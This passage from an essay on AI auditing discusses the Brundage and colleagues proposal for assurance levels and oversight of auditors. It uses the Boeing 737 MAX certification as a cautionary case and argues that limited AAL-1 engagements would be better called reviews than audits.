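The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of the employees who represented the regulator at Boeing felt undue pressure from management. They also acknowledge that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud.

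They reply that the alternative, relying on what companies say about themselves, can be just as misleading. They want every report to state its assurance level and the kinds of problem the audit could not detect, and they want its conclusions to expire when the system changes in an important way. They also want a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, which would help answer the question Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO* of who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments.

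This is a good answer for regulators, insurers and other readers who study the details, but less so for the public. People once mistook METR for an auditor of GPT-4, and many customers would probably remember that a company had passed an audit and forget that it was only an AAL-1. Accountants call limited checks "reviews" and reserve "audit" for more thorough work. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit, so calling it a review would be safer.
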